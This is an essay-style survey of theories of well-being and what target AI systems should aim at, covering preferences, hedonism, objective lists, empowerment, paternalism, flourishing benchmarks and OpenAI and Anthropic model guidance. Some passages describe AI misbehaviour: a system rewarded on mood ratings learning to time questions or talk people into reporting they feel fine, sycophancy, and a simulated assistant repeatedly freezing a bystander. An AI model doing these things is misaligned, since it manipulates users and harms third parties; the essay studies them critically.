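Hausman, who defends preferences as evidence of welfare, objected in 2010 to economists who wanted to measure welfare by happiness instead. He criticised the proposal to identify welfare with a sum of momentary feelings, and Weijers lists him among the many authors who think that the experience machine refutes hedonism. Hausman also argued that "happiness" is too ambiguous to serve as a measure of welfare. This ambiguity matters for AI because a person can be in a bad mood all day and still judge that life is going well, and a system needs a target that specifies which of these to raise.

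An AI that aims at people's mood would need a way to measure it, which Kahneman and colleagues consider technically difficult but not hopeless. People can turn a knob as their feelings change, or report how they feel when a beeper sounds at random times. Facial expressions and physical signs of stress can be used to check these reports, although they match them only imperfectly. Asking about the moment avoids the memory errors that misled the students in the cold-water experiment, and several studies found that giving such reports hardly affects how people later judge an experience. Where only memories are available, researchers can ask separately how long something lasted and how bad it was on average, then multiply the two. A procedure of 20 minutes at an average pain of 3 scores 60, which is worse than the 50 for 10 minutes at 5. What people click on is a poor substitute for these measures,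 since people can want something without liking it.

The timing of the question also matters. Suppose a flattering chatbot raises someone's mood by 1 point during a half-hour chat but lowers it by 0.1 points for the other 15.5 waking hours, because friends seem less understanding. The gain is 0.5 point-hours and the loss is 1.55. A company that asked users how they felt at the end of each chat would see only the gain, while a beeper that prompted them at random times of day would also pick up the loss.

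People's ratings of how they feel are most trustworthy when nobody is trying to raise them. Once an AI system's reward depends on these ratings, it may learn to ask at good moments, make people reluctant to complain, or persuade them that they feel fine. A developer can reduce this problem by having independent researchers sample users' moods and by never training on the answers. The developer could then find out that a product was making people miserable without giving the system a reason to make them say otherwise. Ratings are also hard to compare after drastic changes to a person. Adding them up assumes that a 7 always means the same thing, and Kahneman and colleagues note that this is unlikely to hold between a baby and an adult, for example. If an AI altered someone's brain and they then reported a 10, nobody could be sure that this was better than the 7 they used to report.

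## Should an AI aim at a list of things that are good for people?

An AI that altered someone's brain until they reported a 10 might leave them with no friends, no work and no idea what was happening around them. Objective-list theories, which count several things as good for people, imply that these would be losses even if the person felt wonderful and wanted nothing else. Parfit named this family of theories in *Reasons and Persons*.

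The lists vary. The legal philosopher John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), names life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Guy Fletcher, in a 2013 paper, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Most lists include pleasure or happiness in some form, so their supporters can agree with hedonists that agony is bad for people and disagree only about whether anything else matters.

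### What a list explains

Suppose Ada has a happy life with close friends and real achievements, and a machine records all her experiences. Otto has been in an experience machine since birth, and it plays him the recording with a little extra pleasure added at the end. Hedonism implies that Otto has the better life. Most people think Ada does, and a list that includes friendship and achievement explains why, since Otto has never had a friend or achieved anything. The example is adapted from the philosopher Roger Crisp. Status quo bias can't easily explain people's reaction to it, because nobody has to give up a life they already have.

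A list also helps when an AI can change what people want. Iris the reader and the patient with the knee operation had identical tables of numbers, but a list theorist can tell the two cases apart because exercise restores the patient's health, while scrolling brings Iris little knowledge, achievement or company. For similar reasons, the man who counts blades of grass is missing out, and the girl who has stopped wanting an education would still benefit from one.

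### Who chose these items?

Hedonists and desire theorists can each give one explanation of why good things are good for people, but a list seems to provide none. Friendship is the only item that clearly appears on both Finnis's list and Fletcher's, so one may suspect that each philosopher wrote down what he happened to value.

List theorists reply that a list with one item is no less arbitrary, since hedonists also soon run out of explanations for why pleasure is good for people. This is a fair answer to the demand for a single explanation, but it doesn't settle whether religion or virtue belongs on the list, which anyone designing an AI around a list would have to decide.

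*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests that Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, uses to decide what belongs on a list of things that are good for people. Nearly everyone must want the item, and they must want it for its own sake. Happiness, health, meaning, good character and close relationships pass both tests. Financial security fails the second, because people want it for what it makes possible. The tests are sensible, but the first treats widespread preferences as evidence of what is good, so a list chosen this way has some of the same problems as preferences, including the effects of a shared upbringing.

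### Goods that leave a person cold

A committed hermit neither wants friends nor enjoys company, so it is hard to believe that frequent visitors would do him good just because friendship is on the list. Railton's remark that a person's good must be something they could find attractive applies here.

Many philosophers have therefore combined the theories. Parfit himself suggested that what is best for people might be to have things that are worth having and to want them strongly. Shelly Kagan has explored the view that well-being consists in enjoying the good. A simple version multiplies two numbers:

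Benefit = worth of the item × how much the person appreciates it

If friendship is worth 8 and the hermit's appreciation of it is 0, he gains nothing from it. If counting grass is worth 0, the man who loves it also gains nothing. Someone whose appreciation of their friends is 0.5 gains 4.

This deals well with the hermit, but it implies that the grass-counter gains nothing from his delight, when he surely gains something. Adding pleasure to the list would fix that, but would also weaken the theory's case against Otto's life in the machine. Health raises a different problem, because people who are well hardly think about their health, let alone enjoy it. Much of its value disappears if appreciating something means enjoying it at the time. If appreciating something means that the person would value it on reflection, we need their informed preferences, with the problems those bring.

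Fletcher avoids the extra condition by choosing items that already involve caring about something. Nobody can have a friendship without caring about the friend, so the hermit's visitors aren't friends and don't count as a good on his list. This choice helps explain why the list leaves out health and knowledge, which people can have without caring about them.

A hybrid theory also gives an AI a second way to raise the score. The system could introduce the hermit to people he might come to like, or it could make him crave company by whatever means worked. The formula scores both the same. Adding autonomy to the list would count against the manipulation if autonomy had enough weight. Still, the system would gain nothing from making Iris love something worthless.

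### What a person is able to do

Sen responds differently to people like the hermit. His capability approach distinguishes functionings, which are things a person does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in local politics, from capabilities, which are the functionings a person could achieve. Someone who is fasting may be as undernourished as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could eat. We also can't judge capabilities from what people own, since a bicycle lets most people get about but does little for someone who can't use their legs.

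On this approach, the hermit lacks nothing as long as he could have friends if he wanted them, but the girl who has adapted to having no school does lack something, whatever she says. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play, forming attachments to others and some control over one's surroundings. Sen prefers to leave the list to public debate.

A person could have every opportunity and still live badly. For example, someone with good friends nearby may be too depressed to answer the phone. Supporters of the capability approach can plausibly say that depression has taken away the ability to see friends, but then we can't infer a person's capabilities from their circumstances. We have to know what they could have done, which is harder to observe than what they did. In any case, many supporters regard capabilities as a measure of what a society owes people, and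 leave people to decide how to live.

### A list still needs weights

Suppose Leila is choosing between a job in a mountain village and one in a city. An AI scores each life out of 10 for health, friendship and knowledge.

| | Health | Friendship | Knowledge | Total, equal weights | Total, health doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 8 | 3 | 5 | 16 | 24 |
| City | 4 | 8 | 5 | 17 | 21 |

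With equal weights, the city wins by 17 to 16. If health counts double, the village wins by 24 to 21. The result changes once a point of health is worth more than 1.25 points of friendship, and we can't tell from the list whether it is.

Even with equal weights, the result depends on the scales. If the AI had scored friendship out of 5 instead of 10, the friendship scores would have been 1.5 and 4, and the village would have won by 14.5 to 13. Multiplying the scores avoids this. The village gets 8 × 3 × 5 = 120 and the city 4 × 8 × 5 = 160, and halving every friendship score halves both products, leaving the city ahead. The United Nations' Human Development Index has combined health, education and income by multiplication since 2010. But multiplication has weights too. Counting health twice puts the village ahead, with 8 × 8 × 3 × 5 = 960 to the city's 4 × 4 × 8 × 5 = 640.

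Nussbaum opposes trading one central capability against another and asks for a minimum of each. If the minimum is 4, only the city is acceptable, because the village scores 3 for friendship. If the minimum is 5, neither place is acceptable. Someone still has to choose the minimum and say what Leila should do when no available life meets it.

Leila is the obvious person to supply the weights. An AI could use the list to decide what counts and use her preferences to decide how much each item counts. Preferences would then have a smaller role, because they would no longer make counting grass as good as friendship. If she has no exact weights, the AI could look for a job that is best on every weighting she finds reasonable, as it could for Clara's choice of country.

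### Agreement about well-being

Gabriel's practical argument for aiming at well-being is that people disagree much less about what makes a life go well than about which aims are rational. People who find informed preferences too permissive sometimes turn to a richer idea of rationality, on which spending one's life counting blades of grass is irrational because the aim is worthless. But some philosophers deny that reason can judge aims at all, and those who think it can disagree about which aims it supports. Gabriel argues that most people would include health, security, food, shelter, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth in a good life. He adds that measures based on capabilities have found some acceptance across cultures.

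He is probably right about the comparison, and an AI doesn't need a complete theory of well-being to know that it shouldn't help someone starve. But people agree most about what ruins a life. Two of Leila's friends could accept all of Gabriel's items and still give her opposite advice. They could also accept the items for different reasons. A hedonist, for example, values friendship as a source of pleasure. Gabriel himself concludes only that safety and not damaging people's interests roughly mark the boundary of acceptable AI, and the agreement doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

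### Positive Alignment

In May 2026, researchers from universities and several leading AI companies made a more ambitious proposal in *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on mental illness. A chatbot can pass every safety test and still be a bad influence on its users. The paper calls for AI systems that remain safe and also actively support human and ecological flourishing, in ways that users and communities help to define.

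They give three main reasons not to rely on preferences. First, what people prefer often differs from what is good for them. Users may prefer flattery to truth, for example, or a quick answer to understanding. Second, preferences change with age, circumstances and technology, so a system that learns them only once will go out of date. Third, giving people what they want now can undermine what they want later.

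These points are stronger arguments against training on quick ratings than against using preferences in general. Laukkonen and colleagues want users to decide for themselves what flourishing means and to authorise a system to help them pursue it. That decision is also a preference, though a more considered one than a thumbs-up, so their proposal in effect gives some preferences authority over others.

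They divide theories of well-being into four families, adding perfectionism to hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. According to perfectionism, a good life consists in developing human capacities such as courage, compassion and practical wisdom. They decline to choose among the four because the elements of a good life support one another. Courage and self-discipline, for example, help people achieve things that matter, which satisfies their desires and makes them happy. This is often true, but an AI needs guidance most when the elements conflict. Helen's forged messages would please her but leave her deceived, and a theory that includes all four families gives no way to decide which should take priority.

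Laukkonen and colleagues also argue that no single reward signal can capture flourishing, because it has many parts, develops over a life, and depends on families and institutions as well as individuals. They suggest training separate reward models for traits such as honesty and helpfulness, using records of long relationships between users and AI systems, and giving systems a memory of each user's long-term projects. Separate scores would make the trade-offs visible, but the system would still need some way to compare them in order to choose a single answer.

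To measure progress, they want studies that follow people long enough to show whether an AI builds their abilities or makes them dependent. They also propose quicker signs, because such studies are slow. These include whether a user feels more autonomous, competent and connected to others, and whether the AI helps someone finish a task while teaching them to do it alone. These are good suggestions, but nobody has yet trained a model on the full programme and shown that its users do better.

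### Scoring chatbots on human flourishing

Hilliard and colleagues' Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the technology company Gloo directed, scores models on seven dimensions. Six come from VanderWeele's work: his five components of flourishing, plus financial stability. The seventh is faith and spirituality, which Gloo's team added partly because surveys found that people with ties to an active church tend to do better in other parts of life. That finding is a reason to treat faith as a possible means to well-being, and VanderWeele had already treated religious community as a route to flourishing rather than a component of it.

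The benchmark has 1,229 questions. More than two thirds have set answers, many of them from existing exams, so a model earns points for "meaning" by answering questions on academic philosophy and for "health" by knowing anatomy. For the rest, it writes advice, which another AI model grades. Of the 28 models tested in 2025, OpenAI's o3 did best, with 72 out of 100, and a very small Llama model did worst, with 44. Yet the graders gave their advice similar scores. The small model got 58 on happiness and 88 on health, while o3 got 56 and 92. Most of the gap came from the questions with set answers, where o3 got 78% right on health and the small model 23%. The overall score therefore reflects what a model knows more than how it treats people.

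Hilliard and colleagues combine the seven dimensions with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the seventh root, so a low score in one dimension pulls down the total. They did this to keep high scores in other dimensions from masking a serious weakness. The total therefore depends heavily on which dimensions are included. For example, o3 scored only 43 for faith, and without that dimension its total would rise from 72 to 78.

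HumaneBench puts more emphasis on how models behave under pressure. According to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*, the benchmark's designers gave 15 models 800 prompts on subjects such as body image and unhealthy attachment. Many models scored higher when told to put humane principles first, and most became harmful when told to disregard them. A model's score therefore depends on its instructions, which any company that builds a product on the model can change.

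*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough of these tests. It covers 809 behaviours from 26 benchmarks. Of these, 460 are desirable, such as recommending professional help for a mental health problem, and 349 are undesirable, such as making value judgements on the user's behalf. For each behaviour, an AI model writes three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model plays a user with a hidden aim, who presses the chatbot at planned points in the conversation. A judge model then decides whether the behaviour occurred. Each of ten chatbots has six conversations per behaviour, for a total of 48,540.

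The chatbots showed the desirable behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided the undesirable ones 53.1% of the time. They did worst on learning, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. Some failures took several turns to appear, so a test with one question and one answer would have missed them. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a chatbot that began by asking for a student's own ideas and ended by supplying a thesis, an outline and a complete essay.

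The judge model seems reasonably reliable. On a sample of 18 behaviours, a majority of outside experts agreed with it in 83.3% of cases. However, the experts agreed with one another much less consistently, and they found the examples adequate in only 60.6% of assessments. Some of the definitions are also debatable. ImpactBench counts a chatbot's diagnosis without a clinician's oversight as a failure, but a correct diagnosis could greatly help someone who can't see a doctor. The models' rankings also change with the weights, and MIT Media Lab deliberately sets no single weighting and names no best model.

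None of these scores measures anyone's well-being, because the users in ImpactBench are simulated. MIT Media Lab calls the behaviours proxies and warns that the pass rates come from stress tests and don't show how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Trials with people are needed to check how good the proxies are, and results so far are mixed. Three weeks with a flattering AI made people slightly less satisfied with others, which supports counting sycophancy as a failure. ImpactBench also marks chatbots down for using pet names and for encouraging the user to keep talking, which they avoided in just 1.7% of cases. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with an AI that sought a relationship made almost no measurable difference to people's emotional or social well-being. Researchers could test the proxies directly by randomly assigning people to chatbots with high and low scores and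 following them for a year.

### Rewarding an AI for widening people's options

Some researchers have tried to do without both lists and preferences. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that an assistant should increase a person's ability to control their surroundings, without guessing what they want to do with it. The measure is called empowerment, and it comes from information theory:

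Empowerment = average of log₂[P(outcome | action) / P(outcome)]

Empowerment measures how much knowing a person's action helps predict what happens next. If a woman in a lift presses each of four buttons equally often, and each leads to a different floor, then each floor has a probability of 1 given its button and ¼ overall, so her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a fault sends the lift to the ground floor whatever she presses, her empowerment is 0. A robot that repairs the lift restores it to 2 bits without knowing where she is going. Empowerment is similar to Sen's idea of capability, but expressed as a number.

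Empowerment originally meant the most control a person could have, regardless of how they actually act. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead uses "effective empowerment", which is based on what the person actually does and is easier to estimate. But this measure would make someone with settled habits look powerless. If the woman always goes to the third floor, her effective empowerment is 0 even in a working lift, because her action is completely predictable.

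Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, greater effective empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum for how well people achieve their goals on average. The assumptions include Boltzmann rationality, a long enough horizon, and goals spread evenly over everything that could happen. Real people's goals are not spread like that, so we can conclude little from the theorem about any one person. In a cooperative cooking game, their assistant helped a simulated cook score 91 in a cramped kitchen. The score was 39 with an assistant that tried to infer the cook's reward function, and 69 with one that acted at random.

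Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) have since tested the idea with real users. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, they built an assistant that suggests computer code. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence while typing something predictable, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where a real decision begins. In training, a language model estimated how likely each continuation was, and the assistant learned to write the longest one that stayed above a threshold. In a study, 14 of 18 programmers preferred this assistant to an untrained version limited to short suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the untrained version, and deleted less of the code they had accepted.

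This is a promising result for a small study, although the tasks were short programming puzzles and the researchers judged success partly by asking people which assistant they preferred. An assistant that completes routine code every day might leave a programmer less able to write it unaided, and a study lasting under an hour and a half could not detect that.

A larger problem is that empowerment counts options regardless of their value. Being able to choose among 1,024 phone wallpapers adds 10 bits, while being able to choose whether to see a doctor adds 1. A system that counted both would give up the choice about the doctor to keep the choice of wallpapers. To prevent this, designers have to decide which differences between outcomes matter, and a list like Nussbaum's is one way to do so. Some of the best things in life also reduce people's options. Myers and colleagues point out that a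 family with a child has fewer choices of holiday, and that nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children.

Giving one person more control can also take it from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant moving boxes on a small grid to help a user while a bystander pursued their own goals. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, one that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27–56% of layouts, depending on which actions it could take. Sometimes it stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Assistants that inferred the user's goals reduced the bystander's empowerment more often, in 49–96% of layouts. The rate was highest when they could freeze the bystander, which they did repeatedly.

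Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In about half of the layouts where the bystander had lost control, the bystander now gained some, but the user achieved less. The sum gave both people equal weight, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't show whether that is right. If a nurse's robot is blocking a corridor, for example, the patient trying to get past may have a greater need than the nurse.

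## Who decides when a person's wishes and their good conflict?

Joel lives alone and talks to a companion chatbot most evenings. At eleven one night he asks it to keep talking until seven, when he has to get up for work. The right response depends on which target its developers chose and on facts about Joel that aren't in his message.

An AI that aimed to satisfy his revealed preferences would keep talking, because he asked it to and he comes back every evening. An AI that aimed to satisfy his informed preferences would have to work out what he would want if he fully understood how losing sleep affects him. After his last night without sleep, he was short with a colleague and cancelled dinner with his sister. He may not have connected this to the lost sleep, or he may know all this and still want the company.

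An AI that aimed at good feeling would add up Joel's mood over each hour of the night and the next day. Suppose his mood is 2 while he chats, −3 while he lies awake and 0 while he sleeps, and that it averages 0.5 over the next day's sixteen hours if he has slept and −1 if he hasn't. If the chatbot stops immediately and he takes two hours to fall asleep, the total is −6 + 8 = 2. If it talks for an hour and he falls asleep an hour later, the total is 2 − 3 + 8 = 7. Talking through all eight hours of the night gives 16 − 16 = 0. So the AI would chat for an hour and then stop. But on a night when he would lie awake whatever the chatbot did, stopping immediately would give −24 − 16 = −40, so the AI would talk until morning.

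An AI that used a list of goods would count his health and his sister's company as good for him, however he felt about them. How hard it pressed him would depend on whether the list included autonomy and how much weight autonomy had.

| Target | A single bad night, when he would lie awake anyway | A nightly habit he would regret | A nightly habit he would stand by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed preferences | Keep talking | Keep talking | Keep talking |
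| Informed preferences | Keep talking | Help him stop | Keep talking |
| Good feeling | Keep talking | Help him stop | Help him stop |
| List of goods | Probably keep talking | Help him stop | Help him stop, unless autonomy outweighs health |

Joel sends the same message in all three situations, so somebody has to judge which one he is in. The trials of companion chatbots found small average effects over a few weeks, which are little help in judging one man's situation on a particular night. If he would stand by the habit, more information about him won't settle the matter, because the two targets, his wishes and his good, conflict.

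### The case for leaving it to Joel

Paternalism means overriding or steering someone's choices for their own good. John Stuart Mill made the best-known case against it in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders can, and care more about how their lives go, so outsiders who interfere will often get it wrong. He made an exception for ignorance. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him choose. A night without sleep is more like the risky bridge, and the chatbot has plenty of time to warn Joel.

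Mill's argument was about compulsion by law or public opinion, and he thought people were free to reason and plead with one another, so it doesn't count against a chatbot that mentions the time. It counts much more against one that deliberately becomes dull after midnight or invents a technical fault, because Joel then can't argue back.

The argument from knowledge may weaken as AI improves. A system with a year of Joel's conversations might predict better than he can whether he will regret tonight. But Mill also held that judgement, like a muscle, develops only with use. If the chatbot always sends Joel to bed at the right time, he gets his sleep but no practice at stopping. This objection doesn't assume that the chatbot makes mistakes, so better predictions won't answer it.

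The economist Robert Sugden goes further than Mill and defends preferences that people have not thought about at all. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that we have no good reason to believe in the rational chooser whom behavioural economists often picture trapped inside a faulty psychology. The true preferences of this inner chooser are supposed to appear once someone removes the errors. If what Joel wants varies with the hour and his mood, there may be no correct set of preferences underneath for an AI to recover. Sugden would judge economic arrangements by whether people have the opportunity to get what they want, when they want it and are willing to pay for it. He thinks people can regard their changeable choices as their own without calling any of them mistakes, so what Joel wants at eleven counts as much as what he wants at breakfast.

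This is a good defence of Joel's access to the chatbot, but a weaker defence of how the chatbot behaves when he uses it. If it begs him to stay each time he says goodnight, the developer has helped create his wish to stay. As with Iris and her videos, a system that is rewarded for satisfying wants it has produced will produce more of them.

It also matters who does the steering. Suppose a midnight limit would help 70% of lonely users and harm the rest. A friend can often tell which group Joel is in, but a company that applied the limit to ten million lonely users would harm three million of them at once. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system meant to encourage flourishing may contain hidden assumptions about how to live and push people towards a narrow set of values in ways that look like kindness. When a few companies supply most chatbots, people who dislike one company's idea of a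 good life may find much the same idea at the next.

### Every design has defaults

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reply that leaving people entirely alone is impossible. In their example, a cafeteria has to put some food first, and customers take more of whatever they see first.

Joel's chatbot has to end each message either with a question or without one. Suppose he replies 95% of the time when a message ends with a question and 85% of the time when it doesn't. On average, he will stop after 1/0.05 = 20 messages in the first case and after 1/0.15, or about 7, in the second. At three minutes each, the questions keep him up for an hour instead of twenty minutes. Either way, the ending affects how long he stays up, and he didn't choose it.

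OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on 3 October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, the company updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress more reliably and guide people towards support in the real world. OpenAI reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted, and it now tests models for emotional reliance. The update is probably an improvement for someone in a crisis. But the percentages measure how closely the model follows OpenAI's idea of a good response, and users got the new behaviour without choosing it.

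Thaler and Sunstein conclude too quickly that designers should steer people towards what is good for them, as long as opting out is easy. Designers can't avoid influencing people, but they can choose what to aim at. The developer could pick the ending that keeps people talking longest, the one most users would choose if asked, or the one that seems best for them, and only the last is paternalistic. The developer could also ask each user, although the answer may depend on when the question appears. Joel would probably choose shorter conversations at lunchtime and longer ones at eleven at night. Still, because the developer has to set some default, "we just give people what they want" is no excuse for the question at the end of every message.

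### Guidance that a user has agreed to

Laukkonen and colleagues, whose Positive Alignment proposal would have AI support human flourishing, judge guidance by whether the user has consented to it. In "consented guidance", users give a system permission to help them live up to their own deeper goals from day to day. In "technocratic imposition", somebody else defines those goals or enforces them. A midnight reminder to go to bed is consented guidance if Joel asked last week for help getting to bed by twelve, but technocratic imposition if the company decided that its users ought to sleep more. Laukkonen and colleagues also accept that some people will want a system that simply follows instructions, so Joel could choose one and stay up if he stands by his habit.

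But Joel can change his mind and tell the chatbot at midnight to forget the rule. If it obeys, the agreement does nothing on exactly the nights he made it for. If it refuses, it puts what he wanted last week ahead of what he wants now. One compromise is to let him cancel the rule whenever he likes, with effect from the following day. That works on an ordinary night, but when Joel made the rule, he may not have been thinking of the night after his mother's funeral. A sensible agreement would need an exception for such nights, and someone would have to judge when it applies.

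Consent also doesn't help when users have never said what they want, as most new users haven't. A company can obtain it just by having people tick a box at registration. Laukkonen and colleagues also want communities, as well as individuals, to decide what a system should pursue. If Joel's church chose the settings for its members, the church would have consented to the guidance, but Joel might not have. The distinction works best for people who recently set a goal in their own words with this kind of situation in mind, and the defaults still matter for everyone else.

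### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should aim to meet the standards appropriate to its social role instead of targeting the user's preferences. They argue that preferences change and depend on context, so a system that helps with many parts of life has no stable set of them to aim at. Under their proposal, the people an AI affects should negotiate and agree on its standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. There would be many systems with different standards, rather than one system serving the combined preferences of humanity.

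People already rely on standards that depend on a person's role. A maths tutor who won't do a pupil's homework isn't imposing a theory of well-being on the pupil, since doing the homework was never part of the job. A helpline volunteer may end a call after an hour while an old friend might stay until dawn, and both can be acting well.

Asking people about standards also differs from pooling their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that current methods confuse people's judgements about a particular norm with their preferences all things considered. A rater may enjoy a flattering companion and still think that a good companion wouldn't flatter. If the developer asks only which reply the rater prefers, the data won't include that opinion.

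*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that an assistant must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, under principles that come from fair deliberation and include laws, norms and ethical standards. It also argues that people's relationships with assistants should be beneficial, preserve autonomy, and not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence.

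For Joel, much depends on his chatbot's role. It could be a stand-in for a friend, a sort of helpline, or late-night entertainment like the radio, and these roles have different standards. A company that sells entertainment, for example, has very little obligation to protect his sleep. At present, the developer largely picks the role by deciding how to describe the product.

Suppose the people affected did meet to agree on a standard for companions. Some users would defend their late nights, former users would say that nobody had stopped them, and Joel's sister might come too. To persuade one another, they would have to argue about whether and how long nights with a chatbot are bad for people, so they would use theories of well-being to argue for and against each rule. They might all agree that a good companion respects the user's wishes and cares about his health, but that doesn't determine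 what it should do when he wants to keep talking at midnight. If they can't agree on anything more definite, somebody must decide for them or let each company do as it likes.

So the proposal moves the question, though the move helps in some ways. People would decide in public and in advance, for a whole class of cases, and could revise the rule when it worked badly. They could also agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. A follower of Sugden could accept a single reminder because it leaves Joel free to ignore it, and a hedonist could accept it because Joel will feel better tomorrow. Agreeing on a rule is easiest for roles like the tutor's, where people have had centuries to work out what they expect, and harder for companion chatbots, where they have had only a few years.

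### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

For now, developers write most of the standards. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and reorganised it on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of that. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and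 professional norms.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passages most relevant to Joel. OpenAI rejects both literal obedience and the pursuit of immediate approval, but warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences they have overlooked, or to a chance to think. For example, it can tell someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it. It must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the model should warn people who are being foolish, then let them go ahead.

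A model that followed this guidance would remind Joel about work and the cancelled dinner, ask whether he still wanted to talk, and act on his answer. It would do the same in all three situations, so it would not need to identify which one he was in.

Of the theories discussed so far, this most resembles the informed-preference theory, except that the user has to do the informing and reflecting. Harsanyi's or Railton's adviser could go directly to what Joel would want after that process. Treating instructions as a signal also partly resembles the evidential view, on which preferences are evidence of what is good for a person, though here the instructions are evidence of what the person values. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had defended part of this approach, objecting that a model that used its own view of the good to choose which instructions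 to obey would be making moral judgments on a very wide range of questions.

The boundaries don't come from users' preferences. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already described human safety and human rights as paramount, and Mowshowitz reports that these red lines are unchanged. He regrets that OpenAI has dropped the sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which the company classed as style. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach a model little about hard cases. The angry email seems open to this objection, since most people would agree that a night's sleep might change the sender's mind. It is much harder to decide how a model should treat a man who knows the harm his late nights do him and wants them anyway.

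Anthropic trains its models on a different kind of document, which it calls a constitution. According to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the document explains the reasons behind Anthropic's intentions and describes the kind of entity the company would like Claude to be. *Claude's Constitution* is written mainly for the model, and deliberately uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Claude's reasoning is likely to draw on human concepts. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the gap.

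In a text published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares whether the person has other sources of support. The company wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend who does them good, not out of compulsion. It also considers paternalism and moralising disrespectful, and leans towards autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the person who chooses it.

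This mixes several accounts of well-being. The test of what a person would endorse on reflection comes from the informed-preference theory. Concern for a person's flourishing and other relationships is closer to an objective-list theory. The January text avoids choosing a theory by appealing to what humanity has learned about being a good presence in someone's life, much as Hausman relies on platitudes about well-being.

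The two documents would probably lead to similar conversations on a single bad night, but they differ more over a long habit. OpenAI wants the user to do the reflecting, so if Joel has heard the reminder and wants to go on, the matter is mostly settled. Anthropic asks Claude to judge what Joel would endorse, which gives Claude more reason to return to the subject on the fifth night but also makes it more likely to misjudge him. Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own. Nor does either meet Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' condition. Anthropic reports that many people inside and outside the company contributed to the constitution, as did several Claude models, but contributing to a text does not amount to agreeing to it on behalf of everyone it affects.

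### Are people handing over their decisions?

Mill's worry about unused judgement is partly a question of fact, and *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studies part of it. The paper distinguishes people who ask a chatbot for a verdict on a personal question, as if consulting an oracle, from people who ask for help in reaching their own.

| What the person is doing | Asking for a verdict | Asking for help to think |
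|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone | Is my sister angry with me? | What could explain her message? |
| Judging right and wrong | Was I wrong to cancel dinner? | How might each of us see it? |
| Choosing what to do | Should I move nearer to her? | What are my options? |
| Expressing oneself | Write her an apology. | Make my apology shorter. |

Fifty-two Americans submitted their chat histories through a tool built for the study, giving it about 141,000 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. A language model sorted the messages, and its labels matched those of human experts 72–74% of the time when there were nine categories to choose from. Among personal questions, the odds that a given participant was asking for a verdict rose by 40% a year. At that rate, someone who at first asked for a verdict in half of their personal questions would do so in 58% of them a year later. But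 verdict requests stayed at roughly the same share of all messages, partly because people asked for fewer ghost-written messages. Their overall share didn't rise in a larger public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 either.

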